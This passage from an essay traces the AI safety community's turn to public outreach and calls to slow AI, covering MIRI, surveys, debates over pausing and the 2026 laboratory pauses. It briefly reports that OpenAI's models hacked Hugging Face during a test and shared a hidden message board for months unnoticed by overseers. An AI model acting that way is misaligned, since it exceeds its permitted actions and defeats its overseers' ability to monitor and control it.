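MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build a catastrophically dangerous system with few further breakthroughs. Meanwhile, the public was responding to the subject better than MIRI had expected. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and in March he published an article in TIME that was the magazine's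 most visited page for a week. Many people who knew little about AI reacted sensibly to both. Hinton and Bengio then spoke out publicly, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Bourgon thought the new plan's policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked even less promising. MIRI therefore returned to outreach only partly because it had found that outreach worked. If its research had been going well, a popular podcast and a magazine article might not have changed its priorities.

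The update also included a dissent from someone who referred to MIRI as "we". This person accepted a short-term push on communications and policy but thought research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. They wanted more experimental work and more research on safety standards, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the labs. They thought technical arguments for these readers were scarcer than philosophical ones for the public, and did not expect substantial regulation within one to three years.

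This applied the reasoning of 2018 to new circumstances, and part of it has held up. Almost two years later, MIRI still saw "a long way to go" before world leaders began to coordinate. By then it had also taken up some of what the dissenter wanted by creating a Technical Governance Team, which studies questions such as how to monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. But the dissenter's hope of influencing the laboratories is just as hard to test, and MIRI had spent years trying to reach technical people without stopping the race.

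The *April 2024 Newsletter* (MIRI, 2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" MIRI's new top priority. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their time, worldwide. MIRI appeared quiet from the outside for the rest of the year, largely because staff were busy changing course, according to a member of its communications team (MIRI, 2024).

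MIRI spent about $6.5 million in 2024, according to its *Financial Statements*, with half going to research and 27% to outreach. In 2025 it spent about $7.7 million, more than the $7.1 million it had forecast that December, with half going to outreach and 23% to research. Spending on advertising rose from $250 to $350,309. Alignment research probably shrank by more than these figures suggest, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research too.

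### What the TIME article did to its readers

In the TIME article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computing-intensive processes that produce new AI models. The next month, Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies public awareness, tested the article's effect on readers. Its *AI X-risk in the News* describes seven surveys, each with 50 American adults who read or watched one news item. Before and after, participants named three events that might cause human extinction, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

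After reading Yudkowsky's TIME article, 48% of participants showed greater awareness, and concern rose by 1.3 points. The average estimate rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase of the seven. An item from The Economist raised awareness and concern slightly more. Another TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised the average estimate by only about 4 percentage points.

The 48% figure represents 24 of 50 readers and has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the ranking of the items means little. People who have just read that AI may kill everyone are also likely to mention AI when a survey asks about extinction. The Observatory measured only short-term effects, and its recruited participants may read more patiently than someone scrolling through a magazine's website. Still, the study suggests that a very blunt article did not put most readers off.

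MIRI could perhaps have learned this earlier. The Observatory had run a previous round in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared and months before GPT-4. *Paper Summary*, its account of an earlier study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, reports an average awareness gain of 40%, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Readers may therefore have been open to the argument before MIRI noticed. MIRI had based its conclusion that direct outreach achieved little on a handful of small talks in 2013, and had then turned its attention elsewhere. It could have checked inexpensively whether conditions had changed by surveying a few hundred people.

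Even so, MIRI's 2013 decision to withdraw from public outreach may have been right at the time. People who had never used a capable chatbot had much less reason to believe MIRI's warnings about AI, and nobody ran the same survey in 2013.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's largest outreach effort was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Its endorsers included Bengio, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

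Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. The Wikipedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records that Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari of The Guardian thought that anyone who cares about the future should read it. The Japanese writer yomoyomo (2026), in *触媒としての人工知能*, called Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic the harshest. Becker objected that "superintelligence" is a vague concept and that the book's power-hungry AI has the desires of a Silicon Valley billionaire. The book also disappointed some people who shared its concern. One of them, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and found the book vague and poorly written.

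The reception bears on an old argument about tone. As Astral Codex Ten described it before publication, incrementalists in AI safety think that moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to a plain warning. Each side believes what it says and also thinks its message is better public relations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports the incrementalists on psychological grounds: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers for which they have no personal reference point. The TIME result counts somewhat against this, since readers of a frightening article became more concerned. But they only answered a questionnaire, and people can worry about something without acting on it.

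Most of the claims about the book's influence come from MIRI itself. It reported that the authors' interviews received millions of views and that members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, and this evidence of attention doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

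*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of this outreach, though Soares co-wrote it. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose among ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. This exaggerates the change, because the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

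Newcomers to the arguments shifted most: 60% of the 15 people who had heard only a little about them raised their estimate, though that is only nine people. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The survey measured the effect of an hour with one of the authors, and nobody knows how long that effect lasted. It provides very little evidence about people who read the book at home.

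### Public awareness and its causes

A longer series of surveys allows a rough comparison between outreach and events. In each survey, the Existential Risk Observatory asked roughly 300 Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction in the next century, and counted those who mentioned AI without prompting. The percentages below come from the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and the monthly rates are calculated from them.

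| Survey | Mentioned AI | Average rise per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.3 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.3 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.5 points |
| After summer 2026 | 34% | about 1 point |

Awareness rose fastest in the months after ChatGPT's release and during 2026, and more slowly over the 20 months that included the publication of MIRI's book. The Observatory's author thought that the latest increase might be explained by faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer", when AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and hacked other companies, and did not mention the book. Each percentage could be off by up to about 5 points, and the surveys are too far apart to isolate the book's effect, but they don't suggest that it raised awareness as much as events did.

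The TIME article falls in one of the fast periods, only weeks before the April 2023 survey, so the table cannot separate its effect from ChatGPT's. The book may also have helped in a way the surveys would not measure. People who hear that AI agents have broken out of a laboratory need someone to explain why it matters, and by 2026 interviews, videos and a bestseller were available to explain it. MIRI now also runs AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. If outreach works this way, its value depends heavily on being in place before the news arrives, and years without it are a loss even if the public isn't listening yet.

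Donors' response to the new strategy was mixed at first. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. About 350 donors, 195 of them new, gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched $1.6 million of it, bringing the total to 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) called this the best result in its history. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift made up about 60% of the $16.3 million raised, so MIRI's public outreach still relies heavily on very rich donors.

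## The refusal to argue for slowing AI down

In 2024, MIRI began asking for a worldwide halt, which few people had openly advocated even two years earlier. A slower pace would have given people who feared extinction more time to prevent it, but most of them seem to have thought that asking others to slow down was hopeless or harmful.

Two essays from 2022 explain the restraint. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended it in August, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued against it on 22 December. Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that she had been having this argument with people for many months, so ChatGPT's release three weeks earlier doesn't explain her essay.

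Grace and Alexander both described the norm while it was still in force, but they differ on how strong it was. In Grace's experience, people answered "of course not" and then avoided the topic. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo", though she noted that she saw only one corner of a large community. Alexander wrote that readers of his posts on AI safety asked him about slowing down more than anything else, and he linked to two forum posts in favour of it. By 2022, people could raise the idea in public, but hardly anyone was working on it.

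### Alexander's case for staying friends with the laboratories

Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists go to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI employed two of the biggest safety teams, and people worried about AI risk had founded or funded all three leading laboratories.

He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that would respond to it, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether we would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he admitted that a gap of thirty years might change the answer, because alignment research could advance a great deal. His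 argument therefore depends on two quantities he did not estimate: how much safer the careful company is, and how much the extra years would reduce the danger from whoever eventually builds the system.

Alexander also listed what the community stood to lose by opposing the AI companies. The companies paid for safety research and gave safety researchers access to their newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety, but might come to see its advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also help draft regulation, or slow down voluntarily near the end, as Hassabis had sometimes said he might. Alexander called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

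His essay also shows how little planning supported the cooperative approach. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret. He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard, but when they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point.

### Grace's replies

Grace collected more than a dozen reasons that people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. One was that a huge effort might delay it by only a couple of years. She replied that a couple of years is a lot, because safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly once evidence arrives, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020.

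She also denied that people always build valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have all avoided cloning humans without any explicit agreement. These cases show that societies can forgo something useful for decades, but they are weaker evidence about technologies that give one country power over another, such as nuclear weapons, which were on her list and which several countries built anyway.

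The objection about an arms race got her most careful answer. Suppose two players each have ten units of wealth. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In that game each player should build, whatever the other does. Grace then changed one rule, so that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The expected payoffs to one player become:

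| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now each side does best by doing whatever its rival does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change, so they need to trust each other but don't need anyone to enforce a deal. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, made the same point in a later essay on restraint. He compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best to cooperate as long as the other does.

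The conclusion depends on the numbers, as Grace stressed. With her payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. But she counted extinction as no worse than losing everything to the rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower threshold drops to about 8%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cited put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, so people could accept her model and still disagree about whether to race.

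She also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts nothing into safety, and full caution guarantees losing the race. Full caution is still the better choice, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival and makes the winning AI safer. Grace claimed only that these models were better than the intuition that one obviously has to race, not that they were good.

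Carlsmith pointed out a problem with all of this reasoning. A player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush ahead regardless, and won't even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Grace's good outcome therefore requires rivals who share the fear. That makes restraint harder to achieve, but it also makes persuading people of the danger, including people abroad, more worthwhile.

Others worried about alienating AI researchers. Grace quoted the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as enemies and "Luddites". She answered that most researchers don't want to destroy the world and that many already thought the risk was serious. She wrote that people who feared retaliation should say so and stop describing a request for caution as a betrayal. She added that someone outside the safety community could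 make the request if the community itself couldn't risk it.

Grace addressed the worry that slowing down would hand the lead to less careful developers. She thought it futile for careful people to win a race if they didn't know how to make the result safe either. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but said she had little evidence for this. She concluded that slowing AI was probably a good idea, and that people should at least think about it before dismissing it.

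### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave two main reasons for disagreeing. The first was overhang, the unused computing power and better algorithms that build up while developers hold back. When developers stop holding back, they can use all of it at once, and a dangerous system may arrive with less warning.

This matters more the longer the pause lasts. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, and a pause stops the training but not the growth. Developers could then make a run about 17% larger after six weeks, twice as large after six months, and sixteen times as large after two years. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to a short pause, but a serious one to a long pause that leaves chip production alone.

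Shah's second reason was close to Alexander's. If the public demands limits on companies building artificial general intelligence, the limits may bind the companies that use that term and employ safety teams, while a company that dismisses the idea can say it only makes powerful tools. This objection applies mostly to voluntary restraint and badly drafted rules, since a limit based on what a system can do would cover both kinds of company. Shah also had limited time and preferred to spend it on alignment.

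### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The Future of Life Institute openly broke with this norm three months after Grace's essay. On 22 March 2023 the institute, which had kept the press out of its Puerto Rico conference eight years earlier, published a letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

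On 30 May, a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading laboratories signed. Like the Puerto Rico letter, it did not call for a slowdown.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that spring, held street protests calling for a pause, but they drew small crowds. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, explained that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, among them Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest put no pressure on a company. In March 2026 he organised a march in San Francisco to demand, among other things, that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did.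 It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

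In July 2026, more than 1,100 workers at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wanted the ability to slow down, a smaller request than the pause called for in 2023.

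Even so, the letter is evidence against the fear that asking for slower progress would turn AI researchers into enemies. More than a thousand of them signed it despite three years of petitions and protests. It is weaker evidence about researchers in general, because the laboratories had been hiring from the safety community for a decade.

### Whether anyone slowed down

No laboratory paused because of the 2023 letter. That April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present the delay as a response to the letter, which he complained lacked technical nuance. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter. Within a year, Google and Anthropic both had models that rivaled GPT-4.

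The first real pauses came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had shared an improvised message board for months, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack. By 19 August, Siegler (2026) thought the leading companies were behaving like racing drivers under a caution flag, although they had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

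On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. Altman agreed, Musk voiced support, and President Trump was sceptical. That month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

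Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short in February, but later delayed a model anyway. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) gives the details. The delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress on security disappointed him, and asked Congress to make such restraint compulsory.

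Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. They did not say what role government should have or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

All this also has commercial explanations. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who argued that a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want to see profits. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although that day a broker also rated the company favourably and it joined a major index. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) had raised the same doubt in its headline in September, over whether this was a safety pause or a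 strategic retreat. A company can have both motives, and moving more than 100 people to safety work takes them away from other work. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have chosen on commercial grounds alone.

The letters probably contributed less to these pauses than the hacking did, but they may have mattered indirectly. Amodei took up the July letter's vocabulary two months later, and executives whose staff had publicly asked for the means to slow down had less reason to fear their reaction to a slowdown. Without the letters, OpenAI might have treated the attack as a security failure to fix while training continued, though nobody can check this. The delays were short in any case. Anthropic's six weeks are about a quarter of the pause that the 2023 signatories had asked of every laboratory.

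The pauses also support part of Shah's second objection. The two companies that paused already employed large safety teams, while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, rejected the idea that the industry should slow down. Carlsmith calls using up a competitive advantage in this way "burning a lead", and a company can do it only while it has a lead. An agreement among companies would spread the burden, but it might count as illegal collusion, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

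But Alexander's premise looks weaker than it did in 2022. He wanted to protect the lead of the careful companies, and one of them lost control of its models during a test.

### Polls and the fear of distraction

The community had worried that the public would laugh at the idea of slowing AI, or resent it. Polls suggest that neither happened. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% in its 2023 survey. By early 2026, an NBC News poll found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

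A poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement was more directly about pace. In it, 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for the majority position, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the others.

These polls don't show that the public shares the community's reasons. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. People worry more about jobs, surveillance and their children. Support for slowing down is broad, but campaigners who care mainly about extinction can't count on it to produce the rules they want.

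Critics of the 2023 letters objected instead that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

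That is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers. It doesn't settle whether politicians, who have limited time for legislation, or journalists, who have limited space, let one subject displace the other. It also doesn't settle what months of coverage would do, since participants didn't see that much.

### Crying wolf and political division

In mid-2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the publicity might have succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than a decade away, the alarm might look silly by 2028, and leaders who had staked their reputations on it would be harder to persuade when the danger became real. He suggested admitting uncertainty about dates and building good relationships with researchers who studied present harms. Others replied that AI would keep advancing impressively, so nobody would think the warnings foolish.

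So far the replies have held up better. The AI incidents of 2026 made the warnings look more plausible, and the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose. But the writer was worried about 2028 and later, and he assumed slow progress in his scenario, so his concern hasn't been fully tested.

The other long-term fear was that AI would divide voters by party. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US cited the partisan split among American voters over climate change as an outcome to avoid "at all costs". Concern about AI had not become partisan by late 2025, when Pew found that almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, who disagree on most other issues, both took up the cause.

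This could change quickly now that the industry is spending heavily on elections. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued that a mass movement would take up poor proposals and waste experts' credibility. Organisers answer that Congress will respond to whichever groups turn up. The polls can't settle this disagreement, because Leicht's objection is about which policies a movement would demand.

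### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house.

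PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people in AI safety also condemned the attack, though many strangers on social media cheered it.

If the allegations are right, this is the clearest case of a feared harm coming true. Someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide violence is justified, and public campaigns expose more people to that argument. There had been earlier signs in 2025. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording. Later that year, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a member of another protest group, Stop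 AI, which condemned violence.

Transformer's writer drew the opposite lesson, that the community's long silence had left people's anger without an organised outlet. The suspect's case fits this explanation poorly, because he had found PauseAI and was posting on its server. The comparison with climate change is better, since decades of warnings, many of them frightening, have led to little violence against oil executives.

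The attack doesn't appear to have discredited the cause, since the AI workers' letter came out three months later with the support of two of the companies. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says a radical wing can help moderates by drawing attention to an issue, but violence can make the whole movement feel tarnished. The attack might have had that effect if someone had died.

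### What insiders regret

In 2024 FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose participants for their seniority and their range of backgrounds and opinions, and partly because they were easy to reach. Several participants criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. One question was what big mistakes the community had made.

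| Mistake named | People |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about the three leading laboratories | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leaders | 4 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |
| Advocating a pause | 3 |

The interviewer didn't ask everyone about each item, so the 14 people who didn't mention neglect of the public may still have thought it was a mistake. The same number of people criticised pause advocacy as criticised the earlier neglect. One critic of pause advocacy, Nora Belrose, argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to weak models and push other work to places with looser rules. Of the six people who complained about communication, four thought some advocates were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought the community had been too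 timid about saying that AI might take over.

Jamie Bernardi attributed the old neglect of policy to mistrust of government and doubt that people could coordinate. Elmore suspected that people who enjoyed technical work had talked themselves into believing it was the best way to save the world. Grace had made a similar observation in 2022, remarking that the community met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political ones as reasons to give up.

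In 2023 a LessWrong reader raised the practical consequence of this refusal, asking why nobody had prepared plans and materials for when the public began to listen. Some people rejected the premise, pointing to sympathetic press coverage and British government funding for AI safety. Others said there had been too few people to do the work. Around 2019, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had discussed healing the rift between AI safety and AI ethics before it became a public quarrel, but concluded that no one had time.

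Staff shortages are only part of the explanation. In 2022 a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk drew strong criticism on LessWrong for being too close to political advocacy, and one of the people behind it said the site's norms had discouraged others who wanted to do such work. A researcher who had joined an industry laboratory partly to advise its decision-makers said he had expected the community's requests to grow gradually as more people came to agree, and the speed of the change surprised him. Had he foreseen it, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

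## Holding back from governments

When officials began asking the AI safety community for advice in 2023, it had few requests ready. This was partly deliberate. From about 2016 to 2022, people in the community encouraged one another to research AI policy and take jobs in government, but mostly did not lobby for particular rules. They also tended not to tell officials plainly that AI might cause human extinction.

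Careers advice from 2017 shows this division. In his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours had recently launched when Wiblin mentioned it in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Miles Brundage described four kinds of role: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. Brundage, who worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought research would probably create more long-term value than advocacy for the time being, because there were so few good proposals to promote, but that advocacy might become critical later.

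Carrick Flynn made a fuller case for waiting that September. He managed the institute's AI strategy programme but wrote in a personal capacity. He reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing concrete policies too early. He did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. Only three recommendations seemed robust to him: funding safety research, committing to develop AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments. He had even heard thoughtful people suggest that regulation, or drawing wide attention to AI's dangers, might do harm.

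Flynn's remedy was "disentanglement", research that breaks large, vague questions into ones that ordinary specialists can answer. He admitted that very few people could do it and that he could not explain how. His best advice was to read around the area, find a topic and "do magic". He thought everyone else should build a career somewhere influential, especially in the American federal government, and be ready to mobilise at short notice once the strategy became clear. He later marked the essay as one he no longer endorsed.

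*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a careers guide that uses Flynn's term, gives similar advice. It advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because people could easily make things worse by accident. The guide cites the unilateralist's curse as an example.

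### Policies that might do more harm than good

Open Philanthropy had reached a similar position by 2020. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants in AI governance, explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that he did not know whether achieving the goal would be good or bad.

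He illustrated the problem with two grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which brings its average down to 20.

The second grant is still better than doing nothing. It is the wrong choice only if the funder has a better use for the money, and Open Philanthropy usually did, because it could fund technical research or scholarships instead. The argument was therefore a good one for a foundation choosing among grants, but weaker for a policy researcher who gave up little by answering a minister's request for advice.

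In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and had found very little consensus about which ones were worth pursuing, perhaps even less than a few years earlier. People disagreed about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk, and about whether anyone could align a superhuman system built with current methods. He suggested that people build credibility over many years to prepare for an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century.

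Waiting is most useful when people learn something from it, and here they were not learning very much. Muehlhauser said he and several others had tried for years to work out which goals to pursue, and that it wasn't clear they understood the question much better than before. One reader, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, was surprised that anyone had tried. This reader had asked staff at several leading institutes about gaps in research and had repeatedly heard that policy research was another organisation's job. Muehlhauser replied that there had been a fair amount of private work, but that it usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions.

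If he was right, some of the secrecy was counterproductive. Outsiders could not criticise or improve proposals they had never seen, and officials could not use them.

### Lock-in, party politics and arms races

Flynn worried about locking in bad rules, because it is hard to pass a law that reverses one you recently lobbied for. Brundage argued for urgency on similar grounds. He thought some questions would be easier to settle while AI was less advanced and fewer interests had formed around it. Both were right about how politics works, but Brundage's point shows that holding back does not keep every option open, because an industry with no rules also acquires interests and the money to defend them.

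The fear that AI would become a partisan issue is less prominent in these texts. Brundage, commenting on Flynn's draft, warned that big new government projects might politicise the subject more than was ideal. By 2026 an advocate described partisanship as part of the standard argument against advocacy. People may have stressed this reason more as AI entered national politics, so its influence in 2017 is less certain.

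Some people also feared that telling governments about advanced AI would lead them to pursue it. *AI and policy 1/3*, a forum essay, describes this as an information hazard. An official who hears that advanced AI could be both extremely powerful and hard to control may remember only the first part and start an arms race. People had the same worry about founders and investors.

In 2017, a reader with an inside view of Washington answered much of this in a long reply to Flynn, arguing that delay would let people who cared less about rigour gain influence first. China had released a national AI strategy several months earlier, and American think tanks were hiring. The reader wrote of inaction by the community that "it will mean the implementation of less considered policy". The reader also thought that whoever introduced officials to AI could shape how they saw it, so it would be better if they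 first encountered it as a safety issue than as a source of military advantage.

This reply still holds. Vladimir Putin had said that same month that whoever led in AI would rule the world, so a few dozen researchers could not have kept AI's strategic value secret by staying silent. Their silence could only affect whether officials also heard about the danger.

### The exceptions

The largest exception, though a partial one, came in 2019, when Open Philanthropy funded a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with an initial $55 million. Flynn joined CSET as a research fellow, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. Open Philanthropy described its grants to CSET and the Wilson Center as support for advice to governments and others, especially on issues like technological competition between great powers.

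CSET therefore showed that the community would pay for influence in Washington, but not that it would talk about extinction there. Very few of CSET's staff were motivated by concern for the long-term future, according to someone familiar with the field, and much of its best-known work was on subjects such as the supply chain for computer chips. Officials found this work useful, but it meant that one of the community's main investments in policy introduced AI to them partly as a matter of rivalry with China, which was close to what *AI and policy 1/3* warned about.

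After the European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose systems, the category that now includes chatbots. This was more than a year before ChatGPT, when many of the institute's peers still thought it was too early to back specific rules.

### The reversal of 2023

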